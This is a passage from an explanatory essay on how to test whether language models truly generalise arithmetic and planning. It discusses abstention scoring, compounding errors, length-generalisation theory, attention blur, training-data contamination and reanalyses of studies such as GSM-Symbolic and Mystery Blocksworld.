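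Terven and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On questions like those it had trained on, the component reached 30.9 per cent coverage, compared with 20.2 per cent for a simpler filter, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5 per cent rather than 23.0 per cent. On a second set of questions, it scored below a system that never answers. This is a particular problem for length tests, which deliberately use inputs unlike the training data. Confidence estimates adjusted on three-digit sums may be badly wrong on thirty-digit sums.

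The models Moon tested were small, with none above 32 billion parameters, and the leading models in the Nature article did abstain more at higher thresholds. But for models of any size, a high abstention rate is not evidence that the model is estimating how likely it is to be right, because one line of instructions can produce the same rate.

Scores under a penalty also depend heavily on how abstentions are identified. Moon scored the same 1,000 replies from the model OLMo 3 twice at $t = 0.75$ and got −0.234 and −0.543, a gap of 0.309. For the higher score, a language model judged whether each reply was an abstention based on its content. For the lower score, a reply counted as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I do not know". This difference in classification explains 0.273 of the gap.

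The two methods disagreed on 207 replies. In 143 of them, the language model marked an abstention where the phrase rule counted an answer, usually a wrong one, which lost 3 points. When Moon checked 240 random replies by hand, the language model's marks matched Moon's 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for a grader that used the phrase rule. The milder score is probably closer to the truth, but a reader who saw only the harsher one would think the tested model far more prone to answering wrongly when it could have abstained.

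### Counting an abstention as a success

Sometimes declining is the right answer. "What is 7 divided by 0?" has no answer, and neither does "Anna had 12 apples and gave some to Ben. How many has she left?" A model that asks how many apples Anna gave away has succeeded, while inventing a number is a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues more generally that no model can reach 100 per cent accuracy on real-world questions, because some of them are unanswerable.

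AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests this on 20 models with 20 datasets, including questions with missing information or false premises. Ravikumar reports its finding that training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average, even in fields the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He attributes the effect to training that rewards correct final answers but never rewards declining, so the model learns to always give an answer.

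"I don't know" should still not count as a success on 4,786 + 1,358, because every sum of two whole numbers has an answer, however long the numbers are. A refusal isn't enough even when a problem has no solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview impossible Blocksworld goals, the correct reply was that no plan exists, which a model has to do some work to establish. A careful grader would mark "I couldn't find a plan" differently, because it doesn't say that no plan exists.

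Tests of truthfulness provide a stronger argument for counting abstentions as successes. Stephanie Lin and colleagues designed the questions in TruthfulQA, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, to elicit common misconceptions. A reply is truthful if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A model that gave that reply to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness but be useless, so TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately.

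The convention does no harm there because a second score, for informativeness, shows which replies are empty. Without that score, the result is close to the not-wrong rate, which can stay level while accuracy falls.

### Hedging towards a wrong answer or towards "I don't know"

So far each reply has had a single label. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a label discards most of what the model's probabilities reveal. A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability before it writes an answer, and Burns includes "I don't know" among the options. In his example, two models give the right answer the same probability but divide the remaining probability differently among the other options.

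| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | 40% |
| All wrong answers together | 59% | 21% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 39% |
| Burns's score | −0.188 | +0.116 |

Both models favour the right answer, so both get full marks for accuracy. Model 1, however, puts most of its remaining probability on wrong answers, while Model 2 puts most of it on "I don't know". In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score is

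$$(p_c - P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}})$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the right answer, $P_W$ the total for all the wrong ones and $p_{\text{idk}}$ the probability of "I don't know". The first bracket compares belief in the right answer with belief in wrong ones. The second pulls the score towards zero as the model leans towards abstaining. For Model 1 this gives (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, and for Model 2 it gives (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61. The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer to +1 for complete confidence in the right one, and a model that is certain it doesn't know gets 0. Burns also describes a weighted version, which reproduces the threshold rule: if wrong answers count three times as much as right ones, committing to an answer pays only above 75 per cent.

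Burns used versions of the score to evaluate six models on 12 existing benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model's highest score was 0.19, on a benchmark where its accuracy was 0.678.

The score separates the two kinds of hedging, but it does not reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a model estimates that one answer is 60 per cent likely and another 40 per cent. Its expected score is 0.04 if it reports those estimates and 0.2 if it assigns 100 per cent to the likelier answer. Burns acknowledges that his aim differs from that of proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by reporting their actual estimates.

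It would also be awkward to use on long sums, which have far too many possible answers to list. A tester could instead ask for the same sum a hundred times and count the results. The counts would distinguish a model that gave the right total 40 times and abstained 60 times from one that gave the right total 40 times and various wrong totals the other 60, even though both are 40 per cent accurate.

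### Honesty and understanding

These conventions are hard to rank because they suit different questions. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" to a twenty-digit sum that it would have got wrong. The reply should pass a test of honesty, which measures whether the model claims only what it has good grounds to claim. But it gets no credit in a test of understanding, which measures whether the model has a procedure for adding, because the model hasn't shown that it can add.

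To prove that hallucinations are avoidable, Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the calculator were replaced with the stored table of three-digit sums, the system would still be perfectly honest, but it would have no procedure for adding.

Conversely, a model might work through a twenty-digit sum column by column, drop one carry and state the wrong total with complete confidence. An honesty test should penalize that heavily, and a 3-point penalty would. But the nineteen correct columns are better evidence that the model can add than any number of refusals.

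A test of understanding therefore shouldn't give credit for an abstention or treat it as proof of inability. The model might have answered correctly if it had tried, as o3-mini did with its 13-digit multiplication once its user insisted. The simplest way to find out is a *forced-answer condition*, in which the model must answer every question. In Moon's version, the models were told never to abstain, and they answered between 35 and 61 per cent of the questions correctly. So the models that abstained on nine questions out of ten, when given one extra line allowing it, could have answered many of those questions correctly.

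## Which accuracy curve a genuine algorithm should produce

A genuine algorithm produces a level accuracy curve only if the system always carries it out correctly. A bookkeeper who knows column addition but makes a mistake in one column in a thousand will be less accurate on longer sums, and the rate of decline can be calculated from that error rate.

### Small errors over many steps

If a system has a per-step error of $p$, its errors are independent and one error is enough to spoil the answer, its accuracy on a problem with $n$ steps is

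$$(1-p)^n$$

For column addition, $n$ is roughly the number of columns. The table gives the result for two error rates.

| Steps | $p = 0.005$ | $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 61% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 37% |

With the lower error rate, accuracy drops by only one percentage point over the first 100 steps, so a tester who stopped there would call the curve level. But the same system gets nearly two thirds of 10,000-step problems wrong. Calling a curve level therefore means little unless the tester also gives the range of problem lengths.

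The formula implies that doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy. A system that gets 90 per cent of 20-digit sums right should get about 81 per cent right at 40 digits and 66 per cent at 80. If it gets none right at 40 digits, a constant error rate per step can't explain the drop.

The number of steps can grow faster than the number of digits. Multiplying two $d$-digit numbers by the school method takes $d^2$ single-digit products. With an error rate of $p = 0.001$ per step, a system would get 97 per cent of thirty-digit additions right but only about 41 per cent of thirty-digit multiplications.

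Accuracy in real systems can fall faster or slower than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that some models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, which makes accuracy fall faster. A system that checks its work and corrects nine out of ten errors behaves as if $p$ were a tenth as large.

Unfortunately for defenders of the models, a shortcut can also produce an exponential decline. Take the carrying shortcut described at the start, which ignores anything carried in from further right. In random numbers the columns that defeat it turn up at a steady rate, so each extra digit lowers the shortcut's accuracy by about 5 per cent, just as it would for a column adder that slipped in one column out of twenty. Repeating the same sums can separate the two, because the shortcut gets the same ones wrong every time while the careless adder gets different ones wrong. (This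 works only if the system's output varies between attempts. Otherwise the tester needs new sums with the same awkward columns.)

Other shapes have rival explanations too.

| Shape | One explanation | A rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decline | A general procedure with independent slips | A shortcut that fails at a steady rate | Repeat the sums and see whether the same ones fail |
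| Sudden drop | Stored answers, or a method tied to the training lengths | A limit on the length of the reply or the working | Check whether replies break off and whether the early steps are right |
| Periodic dips | Trouble reading the input at certain lengths | Chance, if each point rests on few problems | Pool many lengths, or write the numbers in another format |
| Level line | Reliable execution of a general procedure | A short range, easy problems, or a tool that does the work | Use longer and harder problems with tools switched off |

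A sudden drop is the most informative of these, once the tester has ruled out a limit on the reply. If a system with a small, constant error rate gets nearly every seven-digit sum right, it must get nearly every eight-digit sum right too.

### How many problems a level line needs

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system gets 100 sums out of 100 right, its true failure rate $f$ could still be fairly high. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of $f$ at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

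$$(1-f)^{100} = 0.05$$

This gives $f \approx 0.03$, so a true failure rate of 3 per cent remains possible. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of problems. It takes about 300 correct answers in a row to show that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Even a small error rate per column matters, because the chance of a wrong answer grows with the length of the sum. A hundred 100-digit sums contain 10,000 columns. If every answer is right, the error rate per column could still be 0.0003, and at that rate a system would get 74 per cent of 1,000-digit sums right and 5 per cent of 10,000-digit sums. So a tester who wants to detect rare errors should count the steps tested, and a few very long problems can be as useful as many short ones.

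### Google's addition test

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published the most detailed accuracy curves for addition, based on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Gemini 2.5. They asked for only the answer and found no other wording that gave clearly better results.

Every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. GPT-5 held up comparatively well, and its accuracy stayed between 70 and 100 per cent. Some models were at times more accurate on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

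The wrong answers are more informative than the curves. Most of them come from two kinds of mistake. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 4,786 + 1,358, shifting the second number one place to the right means adding 47,860 and 1,358, which gives 49,218 instead of 6,144. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

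In a *close carry error*, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Writing 602 for 467 + 235 is an example, since the tens column adds up to 10. Across all the models, 8,081 wrong answers matched only the first description, 9,347 only the second, and 543 both.

| Model | Errors that fit either kind | How the model reads digits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | one at a time |
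| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | in groups of three |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | in groups of three |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | in groups of three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | one at a time |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | one at a time |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

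The last column of the table concerns tokenisation, the splitting of text into the pieces, called tokens, that a language model processes. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a number into three-digit tokens from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token. A 30-digit number makes ten full tokens, but a 31-digit number ends with a single-digit token. GPT-5 does better at lengths that are multiples of three, where no short token appears, which fits this pattern. Each group of lengths contains about 33, enough to show that the difference is real.

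Misalignment rates followed the same three-digit cycle in the other two models that read digits in threes, but not in those that read them one at a time. Claude and GPT-4o also tended to shift a number by three places, whereas the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. A pupil adding in columns has no reason to find 31-digit numbers harder than 33-digit ones, so the dips suggest trouble in matching up the digits, which could cause errors even in a model with a perfect procedure for adding them. Reading digits one at a time does not solve the problem, since the models that did so tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

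Close carry errors allow a direct test of the formula for independent slips. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they set $p$ to its overall rate of close carry errors on these sums. They then checked how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake, which the fit did not guarantee would match the formula. If slips are independent, the chance of exactly $i$ correct close carries before a mistake is $p(1-p)^i$. The results were often close to this, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to err at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

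These errors do behave much like independent slips, which partly supports the models' defenders, but they occur at particular columns. For someone working from the right, a column that adds up to 10 is no harder than one that adds up to 14. It is harder for a system that writes the leftmost digit first, because the system has to judge whether a carry will arrive from columns it has not yet written, and a slight misjudgement matters most at sums of 9 and 10. The pattern therefore looks more like good estimation of each carry than careless column addition. Bie and colleagues similarly conclude that current models rely on error-prone strategies instead of a reliable implementation.

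Their newest model dates from 2025, and there is little evidence on later ones. *LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), tested 67 models on seven multiplications, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

No model was marked correct on the nine-digit problem in May 2025, and some of the large apparent improvement since then is surely real. But the expected answer in the earlier run was wrong because JavaScript, the programming language that computed it, rounded the 18-digit product. The grader may therefore have rejected correct replies, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models. Five correct replies to one problem are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent on that problem. The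 check shows that the 2025 results are out of date for short multiplications, but it does not show the shape of a curve up to 100 digits.

### When a transformer can extend what it has learned

The formula describes a system that already has a general procedure. A separate body of theory concerns when a transformer is likely to learn one. It began with a puzzling result from Zhou and colleagues, whose small networks could count or sort sequences longer than those in training but failed completely at addition.

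Their explanation uses RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose programs describe computations a transformer can perform. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step as often as a long input requires. Zhou and colleagues defined a stricter version, RASP-L, which leaves out the operations that a transformer could perform in principle but would struggle to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions in a text or move to the next one, but it can't calculate the position halfway along.

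According to their *RASP conjecture*, a transformer is likely to stay correct on longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can describe how.
3. The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues base their conjecture on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the examples. They offer the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not claim that the trained network contains the program.

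Ordinary addition fails the second condition for two reasons. The carry moves from right to left while the model writes from left to right, and the model has to calculate positions to match the digits of the two numbers. On sums only five digits longer than those in training, the networks did no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues then removed both obstacles by labelling the digits and reversing the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9". Most networks trained on more than 40 digits in this format could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, including sums with the longest possible chains of carries.

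The conjecture explains why these changes help, but it did not predict all of them. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* had already reported that transformers learn addition more easily when the answer is reversed. Better evidence comes from the task of finding the most common item in a list. The conjecture implied that one natural-looking format for writing out the working would make the task harder, because that format requires a longer program, and accuracy on longer lists did fall.

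The addition results also show that even if a network can't extend ordinary addition beyond its training distribution, it may be able to do so when the same sums are written in another format. Its falling accuracy curve therefore partly reflects the format.

Zhou and colleagues' theory is the most optimistic about transformers, but even they don't expect perfect accuracy at every length when all three conditions hold. They mention noisy training and the limited precision of a network's numbers as likely reasons for some decline.

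*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later proved formal versions of the conjecture. It used a related language called C-RASP, whose programs mainly count symbols and compare the counts. The theorems concern an ideal learner that matches every example up to half its maximum input length and prefers simple solutions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task and the lengths are large enough, this learner must also be right on inputs twice as long as its longest examples.

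They also proved that adding numbers of any length lies outside the class of tasks with this guarantee. To add two numbers, the part of the network that handles the second number needs every digit of the first, so the information that must pass from the first to the second grows in proportion to the length. In the transformers covered by the theory, the amount that can pass grows only with the logarithm of the length.

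The predictions held up well on small networks. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), the networks succeeded on the 13 that had a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. But the theorem covers only two ways of encoding each symbol's position, and it does not rule out success on tasks outside the class, so it can't show that a commercial model is unable to learn addition.

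The ideal learner's guarantee does not specify how long the training examples must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length in general. The required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. This is a mathematical form of Kripke's problem of plus and quus, since two fairly small programs can agree on every input up to an enormous length and then differ, and there is no general way to work out when it is safe to stop checking. If the transformer uses numbers of fixed precision, as real ones do, a bound exists, but it is exponential in the size of the program.

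These results are worst cases. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls them paradoxical because transformers in experiments often generalise rather quickly, and it derives a much smaller bound by measuring inputs in compressed form. The positive guarantees are just as remote from practice. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that they assume an idealised way of learning.

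### The same training, different curves

Accuracy also depends on luck in training. The ten networks in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* all used labelled digits and reversed answers, but their accuracy on longer sums differed widely. The best got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. Changing only the order of the training examples could make a large difference, and a single network's accuracy on long sums rose and fell during training. A published curve may therefore show one lucky network's results rather than what the training method usually produces.

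The errors in these runs looked like slips. Except in two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90 per cent of wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and errors were about equally common with and without a carry. The commercial models, by contrast, had trouble with close carries. The difference may be due to the reversed format, which lets the network write the digits in the order in which column addition produces them. If slips explain all the errors, 98 per cent accuracy at 100 digits implies about 82 per cent at 1,000. The experiment could not test this because it had only 102 labels for the digits.

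Longer training examples helped more than bigger networks did. The best networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could not add longer numbers, while those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. A tester who saw only the networks trained on 10 digits would have concluded that this design could not learn to add.

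### Attention that blurs as inputs grow

Accuracy may also fall because of the way transformers select information. At each step, attention gives every item in the input a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, item $k$ gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Softmax gives every item some weight, however irrelevant the item is. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the selection therefore cannot stay sharp as the number of items, $n$, increases. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, no item can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The difference between scores is limited in this way in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary.

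They measured an average $\delta$ of about 5.7 in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In the most favourable case, the right item has the top score and all the others have the bottom score. The right item then gets 95 per cent of the weight among 16 items, 60 per cent among 200 (the number of digits in two 100-digit numbers) and 2 per cent among 16,384.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention component to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time at 16 items, 89.7 per cent at 128, 53.8 per cent at 1,024 and 12.4 per cent at 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights when they became too spread out raised accuracy at 16,384 items only to 14.0 per cent.

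The theorem does not specify how long an input must be before the blur becomes harmful, and for a large model it may have to be very long. The widest spread they measured in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and in the same favourable case an item with that advantage would still get 99 per cent of the weight among 16,384 items. The theory behind the RASP conjecture avoids the problem by assumption. Zhou and colleagues allow infinitely large weights, and Huang and colleagues multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input's length.

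Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separates this blur from two other ways attention fails on large inputs. In the first, the gaps between the best candidates become too small for the learned scores to resolve, which resembles the weakness of the sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues studied. In the second, small errors build up across repetitions in networks that repeat the same layer many times.

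In one of Mohsenvand's experiments, accuracy fell on larger sets even though the network had learned the right comparisons. The network was trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16, and it was 42 per cent accurate on sets of 4,096. Mohsenvand then kept the learned weights and changed only how the network read the scores, so that it used just the best candidates. Accuracy rose to at least 99.96 per cent at every size tested. The earlier errors came from the soft way the network combined its comparisons.

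That is a very clear example of an accuracy curve that falls even though the underlying rule is correct. But it comes from a single-author preprint and a network built to make comparisons explicitly. Veličković and colleagues warn that the same remedy would lower accuracy in an ordinary trained transformer whenever the wrong item has the highest score.

### Level curves without the algorithm

A flat accuracy curve can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve in Google's test was nearly flat because the model wrote programs to do the addition. Knowing when a sum needs a program is a useful ability, but the programming language supplied the algorithm for adding.

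The choice of problems can also flatten a curve. A system that never carries would get every sum like 4,321 + 1,234 right, however many digits it had. Random sums have a milder version of this fault, because they rarely contain long chains of carries. Zhou and colleagues found that networks that used labelled digits but wrote the answer in the normal order did well on random sums longer than those in training. A curve drawn from random sums alone would not have shown that the same kind of network failed completely on sums like 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every column, once the chains were longer than those in training.

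A system can produce a level accuracy curve on yes-or-no questions by always giving the same answer. In July 2023, the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. All 500 numbers in their test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model could therefore get full marks by always answering "prime" and almost none by usually answering "not prime". Always answering "prime" would produce a level line at 100 per cent on a graph of accuracy against the size of the numbers.

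Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime, and accuracy became 84 per cent for the March version and 51 per cent for the June version. These figures better measure whether the model can tell the two kinds of number apart. The March version did much better than it would have by always giving the same answer, though many of the added numbers are easy to rule out because they are even or end in 5. The June version scored about the same as it would have by always answering "not prime", so its apparent collapse on primes was largely a change in its usual answer.

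## Whether a large input is really outside the training distribution

A level curve can also mislead if the model was trained on longer problems than the tester realises, because the test measures generalisation only when the large inputs lie outside the training distribution. Researchers can check this easily for some models but hardly at all for others.

### Known and unknown training data

Researchers who train a small network know exactly what is in its training data. The network trained only on one-digit and three-digit sums had no two-digit sums in its data, so its errors on them were certainly a failure to generalise. With a commercial model trained on much of the internet, nobody outside the company can be as sure what the data included.

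Such a model can't add random twenty-digit numbers by looking up whole sums. But it may have trained on other twenty-digit sums, since a developer can write a program that produces millions of them. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model handled numbers longer than those it trained on.

The boundary is even less clear for problems stated in words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions may remain. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimates that such rewordings occur naturally at a rate of about 4 items in 10,000. Training three open models with rewordings at that rate raised their scores by 10 to 11 percentage points on questions from MuSR, a reasoning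 benchmark, that they had not seen in any wording. The models generalised only to more questions of the same type.

Because of this uncertainty, a tester may credit a model with generalising when its training data included similar problems, or conclude that it lacks the concept when something else about the new problems caused the failure.

### What else changes as the numbers grow

Longer numbers split into tokens differently from shorter ones, which probably explains the dips in GPT-5's curve. Some rare digit patterns also become more common as numbers get longer. Three neighbouring columns that each add up to 9, and so pass on any incoming carry, appear in about 0.1 per cent of random three-digit sums but about 8 per cent of hundred-digit sums. The reply is also longer, so the model has to keep track of its position over more digits.

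Any of these changes could lower the accuracy of a system that has a correct procedure for adding. A short input can also be out-of-distribution, as the lists of consecutive numbers were for the sorting networks. Several groups have therefore kept the size of their problems roughly constant and changed the rules, the details or the names.

### The same digits in base nine

Column addition in base nine works as it does in base ten, except that a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 467 + 235 is 702 in base ten. In base nine, the right column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the adder writes 3 and carries 1. With the carry, the middle column adds up to ten, which is one nine and one left over, so the adder writes 1 and carries 1 again. The left column then adds up to seven, and the answer is 713. The familiar base-ten answer is therefore wrong in base nine,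 even though the problem has the same digits and the same length.

Wu and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and found that language models did much worse in other bases than in base ten. Some later models do equally well in both, at least on easy problems. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) gave four OpenAI models number puzzles in decimal and in other bases, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle in both forms. Because these two models made no errors, the results can't show whether other bases are still harder for them.

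A lower score in another base would also be hard to interpret. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a reply in which a model adds 66 and 50 in base seven. The model converts them to 48 and 35 in base ten, adds these to get 83, and converts the result back to 146. The answer is right, but each conversion is another chance for error, so a model could understand addition in both bases and still score lower in base seven.

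Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, varied base and length separately. They gave eight reasoning models 50 problems for each combination of base (seven or ten), operation (addition or multiplication) and length (one to ten digits), with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. The extra attempts help to distinguish occasional mistakes from the lack of a method, as they do with repeated sums in base ten.

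### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public set of 8,500 school math word problems, so models may well have trained on it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. Apple's summary of the paper offers the hypothesis that current language models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

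Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty, because the fifty versions of a question are not independent. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change, even when each model was considered on its own.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions, which tested whether models depended on familiar wording, contained larger numbers and so made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the difference by adding up the base-ten logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question containing 2 and 3 scores about 0.8, while one containing 20 and 300 scores about 3.8. When they allowed for the larger numbers, the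 change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The eight models did not all fail for the same reason. Microsoft's phi-2 showed no significant drop when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Llama 3 8B often gave empty answers when the researchers changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

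This reanalysis weakens the original claim but does not refute it. With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can easily miss statistical significance. The models were also small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

The most dramatic result in *GSM-Symbolic* was that adding an irrelevant clause to each question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, which produced a drop close to the original.

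GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected clause mentioned that the goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before, which left two prices that a reader might use. On the approved questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Many of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable readings of unclear questions. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of three or four points. The questions were also chosen by a language model, which may have kept the clauses that language models most easily ignore. When Claude Opus did a more lenient check, it kept 36 per cent of the questions, and there was again no clear drop.

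### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used only small numbers. In their problem, Alice has at most seven brothers and seven sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

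The researchers tested each model at least 30 times on each of four pairs of numbers. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one pair and almost always right on another. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent across the four pairs, and most models averaged below 40 per cent.

As a control, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed only the question. One version asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer. The large swings mostly disappeared, so the models could read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one. They struggled to work out what the original question required. But the control questions are easier, so they show that the models had the separate skills, not that they could combine them.

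The study also found a possible case of memorisation that looked like generalisation. The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, did well on every version of it but badly on a very similar problem that they had not yet published. To test whether training on the published problem could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100 per cent on most versions, but it still did poorly on the similar problem. A month is a short time for a problem to reach a model's training data, so this explanation of Claude's results remains a hypothesis.

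Reasoning models did better, but their results were still uneven. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 per cent. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3 per cent, although it got 94 per cent on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent over three versions of the problem, and their scores varied little. But OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had been trained on similar problems.

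The study acknowledges that it tested too few kinds of problem, but it provides better evidence of a failure to generalise than *GSM-Symbolic* does, because larger numbers and harder arithmetic can't explain the swings.

### Planning problems with random names

In the Mystery Blocksworld test, renaming the actions cut o1-preview's score almost in half. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a November 2025 study, later revised, used the same idea on 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight types. The renamed versions replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans.

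The study also gave the problems to classical planners, programs that search for a plan without using the meanings of the names. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
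| LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 | 0% |

LAMA scored the same on the renamed problems, which confirms that they were logically no harder. GPT-5 matched LAMA with ordinary names but fell well behind it with random ones. The score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in the 2026 revision, dropped much less. The language models must therefore have been getting some help from the names.

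A new problem can still be of a familiar type. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight types of puzzle from their structure, even when every name was a random string. This may have let it draw on similar puzzles from its training. But renaming lowered its total by 7 both on those four types (from 104 to 97) and on the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134), so recognition doesn't seem to explain why it did so well on the renamed problems.

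The random names also led Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason at much greater length, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of its failures may have come from running out of tokens, one of the problems researchers hoped to avoid by not testing larger inputs.

### A perfect score on the common cases

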